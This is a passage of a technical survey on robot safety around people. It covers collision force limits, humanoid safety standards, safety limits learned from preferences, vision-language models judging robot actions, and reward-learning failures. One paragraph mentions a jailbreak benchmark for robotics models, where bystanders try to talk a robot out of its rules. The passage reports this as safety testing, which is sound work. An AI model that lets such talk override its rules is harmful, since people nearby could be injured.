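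Power and force limiting works from the energy of a collision. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* describes how a force threshold becomes a speed limit. If a body region behaves like a spring of stiffness k and may bear a force of at most F, it can absorb an energy of F²/2k. Setting this equal to the energy of the impact gives

v_max = F / √(k × m), where 1/m = 1/m_robot + 1/m_body

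As an illustration with round numbers, if the threshold is 150 newtons, the stiffness is 25,000 newtons per metre, the moving part of the robot arm is 10 kilograms and the body part is 40 kilograms, then m is 8 kilograms and the robot arm may move at up to 0.34 metres per second. With half the moving mass, it could move at up to 0.45 metres per second. The standard treats a hand trapped against a table differently from a person's upper arm that can give way, and the thresholds depend on the part of the body. They may also change, since DIN's *Collaborative Safety* lists a new document on them, ISO 15066-1, as in development to replace the 2016 one.

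### When stopping is not safe

All of these rules rely on the assumption that a stopped robot is safe. Cutting the power is the simplest way to make sure an arm bolted to the floor stops. But a two-legged robot that loses power in mid-stride falls over, and it may fall on the person it was stopping to protect.

In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this the "fail-passive gap". The Siemens team built a conventional safety system around a Unitree G1, a small humanoid that moved a one-inch cube between workstations. Workers could enter through one open side, guarded by a light curtain, which detects anyone who breaks its beams. The curtain and an emergency button sent a stop signal by radio through a safety-rated controller.

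Engineers can calculate failure rates for most of that chain. In a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop, the button and the controller that processes its signal together fail dangerously about 6 times in a billion hours. The design then cuts the power with two switches, whose failure rate engineers can also calculate. The humanoid instead has to stand still and keep its balance, which depends on walking software running on a computer without a safety rating. Ding and colleagues have no failure rate for that last step, so they don't claim that the whole system meets the standard. A neural network that predicts whether the robot can still stop safely might help, but they note that it outputs a probability, not a certifiable guarantee.

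*Built for the Real World*, by the American company Agility Robotics, describes an earlier version of the company's humanoid robot, Digit, that fell when it lost communication with its external safety controller. The company then put a separate safety computer inside the robot and added a controlled stop, which brings the robot to rest before the power goes off. Agility still kept every deployed Digit behind barriers.

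In September 2026 Agility presented Digit 5, which it designed to work without them. *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the robot gives visual and audible warnings before it moves, and that it detects people nearby and stops or sits down if necessary to avoid a collision. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a company video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Kneeling makes mechanical sense because a lower robot has less far to fall and probably needs less effort to stay upright. But it takes time, and a promotional video can't show how often the detector misses someone or what happens if the robot is standing on one leg with a 50-pound load when it detects them. Claims Journal adds that legged humanoids remain less predictable and riskier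 near people than wheeled ones. Digit 5 should ship in 2027, and *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that its safety system will include a pendant that lets a human manager stop a robot immediately.

No finished international standard covers these machines yet. ISO 25785-1 will apply to industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* lists it as a committee draft and shows that consultation has begun. Novanta's *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, from a supplier that takes part in the working group, gives a three-year timeline from July 2025, which would end in mid-2028. The standard will apply only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. Robots in homes and hospitals come under ISO 13482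 and other standards. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* shows a revision of ISO 13482 in its approval phase. Across the research on humanoid safety, Sárosi also found that standards lag behind the technology.

China is moving faster, with its first six national standards for humanoids taking effect on 1 April 2027. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that they recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people. With the braking and reaction times used above, a robot at that speed would need a gap of 0.94 metres. A fixed speed limit is easier to check than a formula, but it doesn't allow for how well a particular robot can stop. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the industry ministry also announced plans for mandatory standards, including one on mechanical safety. The planned standard on ethical design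 would require a user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact.

### Limits learned from people

Engineers can calculate some limits, such as a stopping distance, but not every limit that people would insist on. Some researchers therefore try to learn limits from the same kind of comparisons that others use to learn rewards.

Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, assume that people want different things from a robot but agree on what it must not do. They model each person's reward as a personal part plus a shared part, which is −K in unsafe situations and 0 elsewhere. If a motion has L steps and the personal reward stays between −M and M at each step, the personal parts of two motions can differ by at most 2LM. If K exceeds 2LM, everyone prefers every safe motion to every unsafe one, and a reward learned from enough comparisons ranks them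 that way too. For example, with 100 steps and a personal reward between −1 and 1 at each step, K must exceed 200.

Adding this learned reward to the reward for a new task works less well, because it also contains what the crowd wanted from the old tasks. If one person supplied most of the comparisons, that person's goals can dominate. Lin and Brown instead learn a set of skills that match different people's preferences. A second policy then chooses among the skills to maximise the new task's reward. Since every skill should avoid what everyone rejects, the combination should too.

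They tested this on six simulated tasks. In the table, a task reward of 1 is the reward an algorithm earned when given the true safety rule, and a violation score of 1 is the score of a robot that pursued only the task.

| Method | Task reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward plus learned reward, equal weights | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Choosing among learned skills (two versions) | 0.92–0.93 | 0.02–0.03 |
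| Given the true safety rule | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The skills removed nearly all violations and reduced task reward only slightly. When one simulated user supplied ten times as much data as the others, the results hardly changed, while those of the summed reward got noticeably worse. But the method doesn't guarantee safety the way a barrier function does. On one task, one version still committed a sixth as many violations as the robot that ignored safety, and randomly flipping some of the answers made the robot less safe. The crowd was also simulated, and all its users were programmed with the same safety rule. Real people may agree that a robot must not hit anyone, but the method can't find a shared limit where they disagree, as the corridor walkers did about passing at 0.4 metres.

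Kazantzidis and colleagues asked real users to give reasons for their preferences. A robot that has to break a limit to learn it is dangerous, so they first train a *world model*, a simulator learned from recorded runs. A person drives a car in this simulator for a few minutes, including crashes, and then compares pairs of clips. If she prefers one clip because the other is unsafe, her preference is labeled 1. If she prefers it for another reason, a typical label is 0.75. Under the noisily rational model, a label of 0.75 corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.1, but a label of 1 would require an infinite difference. Training therefore pushes the rewards for safe and unsafe clips as far apart as the network allows.

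In a racing game with potholes and other cars, these reasons could significantly improve safety, or improve the kind of safety the user had named, sometimes while reducing performance or other kinds of safety. The car still plans by maximising a reward, however steep, so a robot that needs a firm limit would also need a filter.

A person could change an explicit limit by speaking, which is a practical advantage over a learned reward. If someone asks the robot in the braking example to keep back, its controller could raise m from 0.25 to 0.75 metres. At 1 metre per second, the robot would then stop accelerating at 1.45 metres instead of 0.95. A cautious designer would let speech increase the distance but never reduce it below the original value, so that a misheard word could not remove the protection.

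### Hot tea over a child

One objection to the limits in this section is that they describe shapes, speeds and forces, while much of the danger in a home depends on what things are. Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of hot tea across a kitchen and passes 60 centimetres above a child sitting on the floor. The arm may well satisfy every limit, because it moves slowly, could stop in time, and has joints too weak to bruise anyone, yet if the cup tips, the child is scalded. This kind of danger is hard to cover in standards too. The draft of ISO 25785-1 leaves out hazards from loads that are dangerous by nature, such as molten metal and acids.

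Defenders of fixed limits can reply that the geometry was merely incomplete. Once the robot knows that the cup is hot, a designer can forbid it from bringing the cup within half a metre, measured horizontally, of anyone below the cup, and an ordinary filter can enforce that limit. The risk fields that Chen and colleagues built from filmed distances between objects work much like this. But something must first recognise the tea and the child, which a distance sensor cannot do.

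Reichwein would object to this, because he insists that the layer which refuses an action "must not interpret". He argues that a model judging whether a motion is acceptable can be wrong in the same unpredictable ways as the policy it supervises, so the harm has no bound. He is right about the final layer, but a model that interprets the scene can work in an earlier layer, where it may add limits but never remove them. If it mistakes cold water for hot tea, the robot takes a longer route. If it fails to notice the tea, the child is protected only by the existing distance and force limits, which do not prevent a spill.

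## Using large AI models to judge robot behaviour

To keep hot tea away from a child, a robot has to recognise that tea scalds and that the child might stand up. A large AI model can learn such facts from its training data, without an engineer writing them down. A *language model* learns by predicting text in a huge amount of writing, and a *vision-language model* learns from images and video as well. This material includes safety manuals, accident reports, advice on manners and videos of people squeezing past each other in corridors. Some roboticists therefore argue that these models already contain much of the information about what people expect from a robot, including expectations that a designer would forget to put into a reward.

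There is good evidence for part of this. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave models short descriptions of risky situations and asked which of four injuries was most likely. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3% correct. Newer models have since replaced all three.

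But a model can correctly predict that people dislike being crowded and still be a poor guide to what w should be. Advice on manners includes leaving others some room, but it seldom covers how many seconds of delay that room is worth. By that advice, route B is better in the corridor, but the choice is unclear if the wider route takes ten seconds longer.

Researchers have used this knowledge in three main ways: models write reward functions, score videos of robots, or apply written rules. (Hwang and colleagues used a language model more modestly, to mark which measurements an instruction was about.)

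### Language models that write the reward

*Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) splits the writing of a reward function into two steps. A language model first expands the user's instruction into a fuller description of the motion, such as how high the body should be and which feet should touch the ground. It then turns the description into code that sets the targets and weights of reward terms that engineers had prepared. A fast planner finds a motion that scores well, and the user can watch it and ask for a change. The system handled 90% of 17 tasks, compared with 50% for a language model that could only combine ready-made skills.

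In the corridor, a nurse could tell such a robot to keep further from people. The model might raise w from 1 to 3, and the robot would switch to route B. She never has to state a weight, because she can keep asking for changes until the robot's motion looks right to her.

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write complete reward functions instead of relying on prepared terms. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions from a simulator's source code and a one-sentence task description. Eureka trained a policy with each one and scored the policies with a *fitness measure*, a simple test of success that the researchers supplied. GPT-4 then received the best reward function and a record of how the value of each of its terms changed during training, and wrote 16 more. After several rounds, the resulting rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

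This loop can discard the language model's knowledge of manners. Suppose the fitness measure in the corridor is travel time, and the model writes one candidate with w = 4 and another with w = 0. The loop keeps the second because it produces the faster route A. The fitness measure, which a person wrote, determines which candidates survive, regardless of how considerate they are.

Putting people in its place changes the result. When Ma and colleagues let a person comment on the gait of a simulated running humanoid, the robot learned to run more slowly and steadily, and most of the 20 people who compared the two gaits preferred it to the one from the automatic loop. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2025), in *REvolve*, let people's comparisons decide which reward functions survive. People watched pairs of videos, including simulated driving, and the researchers turned their choices into Elo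 ratings, the system used for chess players. Elo predicts that the higher-rated option wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is the difference in ratings. This is the noisily rational model on another scale. If people with w = 4 and β = 1 pick route B 73% of the time, its reward function ends up about 174 points ahead and survives.

This method requires people to watch new videos in every round. Comparing every pair among 16 candidates takes 120 comparisons, or about 20 minutes at ten seconds each, though a rating system can work with fewer. The viewers also see the robot on a screen, which may not show them how it feels to be passed at 0.4 metres. However, the resulting reward is written as code, so an engineer can check it for loopholes, just as with a comfort formula.

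### Vision models that score a video

Some behaviour is hard to score in code. For example, a simulator has no variable for whether a towel is neatly folded. A vision-language model can instead compute the reward directly from video of the robot. Developers usually train such a *reward model* on recordings of successful runs, labelling each frame by how far through the task it comes, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The model learns to predict that number from the images and the instruction.

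These labels suit clean demonstrations. If a robot carries a cup most of the way to a shelf, drops it and picks up the pieces, nobody can easily say what its progress was at each moment. Robometer, a general robot reward model from March 2026, therefore also trains on comparisons between trajectories. If S is the total score the model gives a video, a common training penalty for one comparison is

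loss = log[1 + exp(S(worse) − S(better))]

If the model gives a successful run 2 points and a failed one 1 point, the loss is 0.31. If it swaps the scores, the loss is 1.31, so training pushes the scores towards the right order. The label only has to identify the better run, so failed runs are useful training data. *Large Reward Models*, from the same month, uses vision-language models to supply rewards while a robot practises, so the robot can improve on its own attempts.

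Both models are built to score how well a task is going, not how comfortable people nearby are. In the corridor, routes A and B both end with the parcel delivered, so rewarding each increase in progress gives both the same total. Any discounting or time penalty then favours route A, which is quicker. If the two routes were compared and labelled by task success, the result would be a tie.

The mathematics would work equally well with other labels. Researchers could ask people who had stood in the corridor which pass they preferred, and train the same network on their answers. They would also have to check that the camera records the whole pass. The person leaves the view of a forward-facing camera on the robot just as the robot comes alongside, so the video may be missing the closest part.

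Judging progress is difficult. In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a vision-language model that plans a robot's work and tracks its progress. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that it sorts video frames into five levels of progress with 57.4% accuracy, compared with 20% for random guessing, and that it outperforms competing models. In another test, the model has to find the moment when something important happens, such as when to stop pouring coffee. It was right 91.3% of the time, with an average error of 0.96 seconds.

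That is good enough to help a robot notice a failed step and retry it. Using such scores as a reward is riskier, because a robot that practises thousands of times may find motions that the scorer overrates and repeat them. The timing also matters near people, because at the speeds used earlier, a robot and an oncoming pedestrian close a gap of 2.3 metres in 0.96 seconds. However, the test measured events in tasks, not people's movements.

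### Rules made from injury reports

A person can also give the model a list of rules in ordinary language, which roboticists call a *robot constitution*, and ask whether an action breaks any of them. One rule might forbid carrying hot liquids over anyone's head. Before a robot arm lifts a mug of tea, the model receives the constitution, the camera image and the proposed action, and judges whether the robot should go ahead. Unlike a distance limit, the rule needs no coordinates, but the model has to judge whether the mug is hot and whether a nearby child counts as underneath it.

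Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, built both a test of how well AI models judge robot behaviour and a way to write the rules for that behaviour. Their ASIMOV benchmark contains 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. They started from images of real scenes and from hospital injury reports, which include dangers that few rule-writers would think of. They then used text and image generators to turn this material into situations that a robot might face.

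The constitutions came from the same material. A model derives specific rules from dangerous situations, rather than from a general principle such as "do no harm", and then condenses them into a shorter list that people can read and edit.

With the best generated constitution, the model's judgements matched the benchmark's answers 84.3% of the time (the alignment rate). This was higher than with no constitution or with constitutions written by people. One plausible reason is that abstract rules don't identify specific hazards. A robot told never to harm a human still has to work out that a grape can choke a toddler, while a rule drawn from an injury report may mention small round food. But the generated rules and the test both came from records of real harm, so the advantage might be smaller in other kinds of situation.

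A disagreement rate of 15.7% is about one case in six. The rate may be lower for a household robot, because most of its daily actions are easier to judge than the cases in a benchmark built around danger. Some of the disagreements may also be refusals of harmless requests, which are annoying but injure nobody. Still, no engineer would accept that error rate in an emergency stop, and the result supports Reichwein's view that a model which interprets the scene should not make the final decision.

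Hospital records also leave out most of what this report calls comfort, because people don't go to an emergency department when a delivery robot brushes past them. A constitution based on these records may keep a robot from scalding people but still allow it to take route A, so rules about startling or crowding people would have to come from another source.

### From knowing the danger to choosing the action

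Jindal and colleagues built a second version, ASIMOV-2.0, which shows the limits of the models' knowledge. They started with 2023 injury reports from a system covering about 100 American hospitals. One model turned each report into a scenario and a possible action, and another criticised the result until it was good enough. Five people then answered the safety questions about each scenario, and the researchers dropped those on which the five disagreed. That left 319 written scenarios. The researchers also generated 287 short videos.

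| What the models had to judge from text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The likeliest injury | 92.3% (average of three leading models) |
| Whether the risk is severe | 88.7% (average of three leading models) |
| What effect a given action has on the danger | 74% (best) |
| How severe the danger is after that action | 66% (best) |

The models were better at naming a danger than at judging how an action would affect it. In one case, a child had a pill, and the proposed action was to point at him and tell his grandmother. A model has to judge whether this would remove the risk, reduce it or do nothing. Judging the action matters most for a robot, because rewards and vetoes apply to actions.

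Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised risks less accurately in video than in text. Accuracy fell by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5, and by less for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When asked to identify the last moment at which a humanoid could still have prevented the injury, Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average.

A third test gave models a robot's physical limits and an image. In one example, each arm could carry 10 kilograms, the robot had to use both arms for anything between 10 and 20, and it could not lift anything heavier. The model had to point to the objects the robot could safely pick up. It failed if it pointed to a forbidden one, and the models did so in 38.6% to 75% of cases. They did worst with rules about grippers, such as where to hold an object so that it doesn't swing round and slip out. People write far less about what a two-fingered clamp can hold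 than about heavy boxes, so this is roughly where one would expect models that learn from human text to know little.

Models violated fewer limits when they reasoned for longer before answering, and Jindal and colleagues improved the results further by training models on worked examples of such reasoning. But longer reasoning delays the robot's response. A robot about to hand over a pan can perhaps wait a few seconds, but one rolling towards a pedestrian cannot. The smaller, faster models that could run on a robot generally scored lower.

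### Gemini Robotics near people

Google DeepMind's robots use separate models for reasoning and movement. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), the reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, monitors the room, plans the steps and talks to people. It sends each step to a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. The reasoning model can therefore reject a step or stop the robot.

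ER 2 did better than its predecessor and other leading models on a human-proximity benchmark, which tests how well a model detects people. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. Parada adds that the model can bring a robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close, and calls this a key requirement in collaborative safety standards.

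The standards also require the stop to work reliably, but Google DeepMind doesn't offer it as a protective device. The company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which describes the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5, calls the same function ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), its official description of the newer model, tells users not to rely on the robotics models for safety-critical work, including healthcare, transportation and any other use where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone.

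Speed is one reason for caution. The industrial arm in the previous section needed a gap of 1.48 metres at 1 metre per second, because its safety system reacted in 0.15 seconds. If a model took a full second to notice a person and order the stop, the same formula would give

1.6 × (1.0 + 0.4) + 1.0 × 1.0 + 0.20 + 0.25 = 3.69 metres

which is more room than many kitchens have. One second is only an illustration, but designers need the real figure before they can use such a model to keep a safe distance.

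The model can still add protection to a certified scanner. Google DeepMind compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, which all have holes, but few that line up. If a model detected 99 of every 100 people the scanner missed, it would remove nearly all of the remaining risk. It could do this only if the two fail for different reasons. A stack of boxes that hides a person from the scanner's laser may well hide them from the model's camera too.

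Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic with ER 2 to test how well the reasoning model supervises the model that moves the robot. The benchmark tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe calls to the other model, predicts when a task is impossible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. The last test resembles the assistance game, but ER 2 has no explicit probabilities from which to calculate the value of asking, so it has to judge when it is unsure.

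In November 2026, Google DeepMind released its next model for controlling robot movement. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable, with better dexterity, reliability and safety. *Google DeepMind releases new advanced robotics AI model* (Dotson, 2026) reports that the model packed car parts at Mercedes-Benz with a 96% success rate. It is also easier to steer physically and comes with a new benchmark for *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules. A robot that takes its rules as text needs this kind of test because bystanders can also speak to it.

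*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Blanco, 2026) reports improvements in safe task completion of 43% near people and 33% around obstacles. The starting rate matters as much as the gain. If 43% is a relative increase, it could take a robot from 50 safe completions in 100 to about 72, or from 65 to 93, and a hospital would treat those two robots very differently. A person may also have to step back for the robot to complete a task safely, so a safe completion is not necessarily comfortable for them.

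### Where an imitator's objective lies

Developers often train a vision-language-action model by imitation. People operate robots by remote control, and the network learns to produce the same movements from the same images and instructions. Nobody writes a reward function, but this may not remove the problem of choosing one.

Training still maximises something, namely the probability of the recorded actions:

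objective = sum over recorded steps of log P(recorded action | images, instruction)

The objective has no term for comfort or speed, so those preferences enter through the recordings. If eight of ten operators in the corridor take route B, the best fit is a robot that takes it 80% of the time. Abbeel and Ng's method reached the same mixture by matching averages, and here there is no weight for anyone to read or correct.

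A robot that learns from recordings of human operators may pick up useful behaviour that nobody thought to specify, such as slowing down near children. But its objective then depends on who made the recordings and which ones the company kept. Suppose an engineer discards every run longer than 10.5 seconds because slow runs look like poor examples. Only the two runs on route A remain, so the robot learns to brush past people every time, and the engineer has given it a preference for speed without writing a reward.

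Recordings can also leave people out. For safety, a company may keep everyone else away while operators collect data, so the robot gets no examples of how to move around a bystander. A designer who tunes a reward in an empty building has the same problem. Parada reports that the smaller on-device version of Gemini Robotics 2 adapts to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. That saves a lot of work, but such a small set can easily include no one walking past. Google DeepMind (2026) lists the on-device model's limited ability to generalise to unfamiliar tasks as a weakness.

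A written reward often returns later. An imitator tends to inherit its operators' pace and mistakes, so developers may let it practise and reward it for succeeding or finishing sooner. To keep it from forgetting what it learned, they commonly penalise it for moving away from the original policy. If τ is the strength of that penalty, the best new policy is

P_new(route) ∝ P_old(route) × exp(reward(route) / τ)

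The table applies this to the robot that takes route B 80% of the time. One version of the reward counts only time, and the other also counts intrusion, with w = 4.

| Strength of the penalty, τ | Chance of route B, time only | Chance of route B, time and intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 71% | 87% |
| 1 | 60% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 97% |
| 0.25 | 7% | more than 99% |

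A reward for speed gradually removes the courtesy that the operators demonstrated. If the reward counted only whether the parcel arrived, both routes would score the same and the robot would keep its 80%. However, discounting during practice would again favour the faster route. Including intrusion in the reward strengthens the courtesy, but an engineer then has to choose τ as well as w and the features.

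## Whether people's actions and choices show what they want

Demonstrations, comparisons and pushes are all records of what people did, and robots usually use the noisily rational model to infer from them what people want. Researchers disagree about how far to trust this inference. In its favour, the model predicts taxi routes and pedestrians' paths fairly well. But people may not want a robot to act as they would themselves, and several experiments have tested whether they do.

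### How people drive and how they want to be driven

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had 15 students drive a simulated car along a 9.6-mile track. In a later session, the students rode as passengers while the car handled some of the same traffic situations in an aggressive style, a defensive style, another participant's style and their own. Nobody told them that one style was theirs. The researchers also changed the scenery, reordered the situations and smoothed the steering, because people in a pilot study had recognised their own driving by its quirks.

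The researchers combined measurements such as the gap to the car in front and the speed at intersections into a defensiveness score. On average, people preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012), but the difference was significant on only two of the four tasks. Six of the 15 people never preferred a style other than their own. The test also counts each person at least four times, once per task, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

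People were also poor at recognising their own driving. On each task, 80 to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to theirs, but 46 to 67% had identified the wrong style. If a company asked these people whether a car should drive like them, most would probably say yes, but some would dislike a car that did.

*Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar test in a simulator that moves with the car. Ten of the 42 participants dropped out with motion sickness. The other 32 were driven along a winding country road in four styles. One style replayed the participant's own steering, which the researchers had secretly recorded.

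| Style | Comfort (out of 10) | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Passive: gentle, moves away from oncoming trucks | 8.40 | 3.95 |
| Stays in the centre of the lane | 7.92 | 3.89 |
| Replay of the person's own steering | 7.06 | 3.55 |
| Sporty | 5.80 | 3.04 |

Only 18% of participants clearly recognised the replay of their own driving. The simulator controlled the speed, so the result applies to steering but not to speed or following distance. Half of the participants had never driven a simulator, and the replay reproduced any mistakes exactly, so some of them may have disliked their mistakes more than their driving style.

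*Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* also found that people often preferred automated driving with lower speeds and larger following distances than their own. However, Haselberger and colleagues call earlier findings inconclusive, since some studies found that people prefer their own style and others found that the preference depends on age.

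A mismatch of this kind would be a serious problem for a robot that learns from how people move. The ten walkers in the corridor example gave w ≈ 4.8, so a robot that learned from them would accept a detour of up to 2.4 seconds to take the wider route. If the same people wanted a robot to be twice as careful as they are, the right weight would be 9.6 and the robot should accept a detour of up to 4.8 seconds. Recording a thousand more walks would make the estimate of w more precise but would not move it toward 9.6, because the error is not random.

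The driving studies don't show whether the corridor estimate is wrong, or in which direction, because the people questioned were passengers, not people whom a delivery robot passes.

Comfort measurements and comparisons of robot motion are better evidence of what people want, because people judge the robot's behaviour instead of supplying their own. Guiding a robot arm by hand is somewhere in between, and Basu and colleagues warn that people may be unable to demonstrate the style they would like.

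### When the robot lacks the feature that matters

Comparisons and corrections can still mislead a robot that has no feature for what the person cares about, as orders did in Hadfield-Menell's simulations. But the robot can sometimes detect the problem.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot estimate how well any of its candidate rewards explains what a person did. They do this with β from the noisily rational model. Most methods fix β in advance, but here the robot infers it together with the weights θ:

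P(θ, β | input) ∝ P(input | θ, β) × P(θ, β)

If some list of weights makes the input look nearly optimal, that list gets a high β. If the input looks like a poor attempt under every list, β is low for all of them. At β = 0 every input is equally likely whatever the weights are, so the robot learns nothing about θ. (Larger weights with a smaller β predict the same choices, as in the corridor, so the researchers fix the overall size of the weight list to make β comparable.)

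In one experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup. The robot's reward function had features for efficiency, height above the table and distance to a laptop. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weights for these features. When people kept the cup away from their own bodies, the robot had low confidence in every candidate set of weights, because it had no feature for distance to a person. But from a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently drew the wrong conclusion about what people wanted.

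For pushes, the robot needs a faster estimate. It compares the person's push u with u*, the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount:

β = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Here k is the number of directions she can push in, and λ is the weight on her effort. If a much gentler push would have had the same effect on the robot's features, she was probably trying to change something else.

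Suppose a robot arm carries a thin china cup high above a table. A woman pushes the arm down with a force of 10 newtons, because the cup would break if it fell from that height. The robot has no feature for fragility. Let k be 3 and λ be 0.01.

If the robot also has no feature for height, it may detect only that the cup moved slightly further from a laptop. A sideways push of 2 newtons would have moved it as far from the laptop, so β = 3 / [0.02 × (100 − 4)], or about 1.6. If the robot does have a feature for height, her push was an efficient way to change it. With a gentlest equivalent push of, say, 9.5 newtons, β = 3 / [0.02 × (100 − 90.25)], or about 15.

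Bobu and colleagues use pushes whose purpose they already know to convert β into a probability that the robot has the relevant feature. When that probability is low, the robot updates its weights less than usual. The robot without a height feature therefore learns almost nothing from the push and keeps carrying the cup high. The robot with one learns to carry things low, which is correct for the china cup but unnecessary for sponges and towels.

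More varied input can expose the mistake. If the woman pushes the arm down whenever it carries china and leaves it alone when it carries a sponge, no single weight on height explains both, so the robot's confidence should fall. But with a long enough list of features, some combination will explain nearly anything, so a robot with many features needs more examples to find out that one is missing. The robot also can't tell from a low β whether it lacks a feature or the person doesn't behave as the noisily rational model assumes.

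In a study with 12 other people, the method reduced errors when the robot lacked the feature people were correcting, and it made no significant difference when the robot had that feature. Participants noticed less unwanted learning but did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. That makes sense, because the robot had only learned to ignore input it couldn't explain. The researchers also suggest that the robot could stop and ask.

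### Teaching the missing feature

If the robot asks, the woman needs a way to show it what fragility has to do with height. One approach is to give it a sequence of situations that runs from bad to acceptable. She could hold the china cup high and lower it in steps, then do the same with a plastic cup and mark every height as equally acceptable. A neural network f takes in the height and the object and learns to give worse situations higher values. For any two steps in the china sequence, training raises

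P(earlier step is worse) = exp(f(earlier)) / [exp(f(earlier)) + exp(f(later))]

The robot adds f to its list of features and learns the weight on it from further pushes or comparisons. Ngui and colleagues similarly train a feature from scene edits.

This works only if the robot's sensors can tell china from plastic. A large AI model could help by identifying the material and suggesting fragility as a feature, though the woman would still have to show how much fragility matters to her.

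A network given all the raw measurements may still fail to work out the features by itself. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this with a simulated arm that scratches an itch. A proper scratch needs contact at the right spot, some movement across the skin and limited force. The network received all the measurements needed to recognise one, but it failed to learn a useful reward, even when the researchers enlarged it and gave it more data. Performance improved greatly when they added one feature that recorded whether a scratch had happened.

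### Right answers for the wrong reason

In the same work, Tien and colleagues show that a learned reward can predict preferences almost perfectly and still produce terrible behaviour. For each of three simulated tasks, they trained reward networks on 52,326 comparisons answered by a computer with access to the true reward. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

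| Task | Test comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards gave the bad behaviour higher scores than the good behaviour, so the training algorithm was not at fault. In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward movement towards the back of the head, which is the same as movement towards the mouth until the spoon reaches it. The robot then moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

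*Causal confusion* occurs when a learned reward depends on something that merely accompanies what people care about. Suppose people compare pairs of robot routes in a corridor and always prefer the wider one, which also always runs along the left wall. A reward for staying left predicts every answer correctly, and more comparisons from the same corridor won't reveal the error. But when somebody walks along the left wall, the robot heads towards them. Training a robot on the reward makes the problem worse, because the robot searches for the motions that score highest, and these are often unlike any that people compared.

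The network also did worse when it received irrelevant measurements, such as joint speeds in the reaching task. Noisy answers harmed the robot's behaviour while test accuracy stayed high, even when the noise followed the noisily rational model exactly. A missing measurement was just as harmful. When the reward network for feeding couldn't detect the food, success fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth after spilling the food.

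These results weaken the case for training a large network on comparisons and judging it by how well it predicts further comparisons. A short formula is less prone to such errors because it has fewer irrelevant inputs and an engineer can read it. People could also catch the errors by watching the trained robot and answering new questions about what it does. Tien and colleagues tested this repeated questioning only in a preliminary way. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti choose further questions using the reward model's uncertainty and the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C.

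### Asking people why

Another remedy is to ask for reasons, as with the nurse who said she picked route B because of the distance. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, use such reasons to limit what the reward can learn from a comparison. A language model turns the reason into a list of numbers, ψ, and a second network turns each motion into a list of the same length, φ. The method splits φ into a part that points in the same direction as ψ and a remainder:

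φ_reason = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ and φ_rest = φ − φ_reason

Each part contributes to the reward. Training requires the first part to explain the person's choice. In one version, training also penalises the squared difference between the rewards that the remainder gives the two motions.

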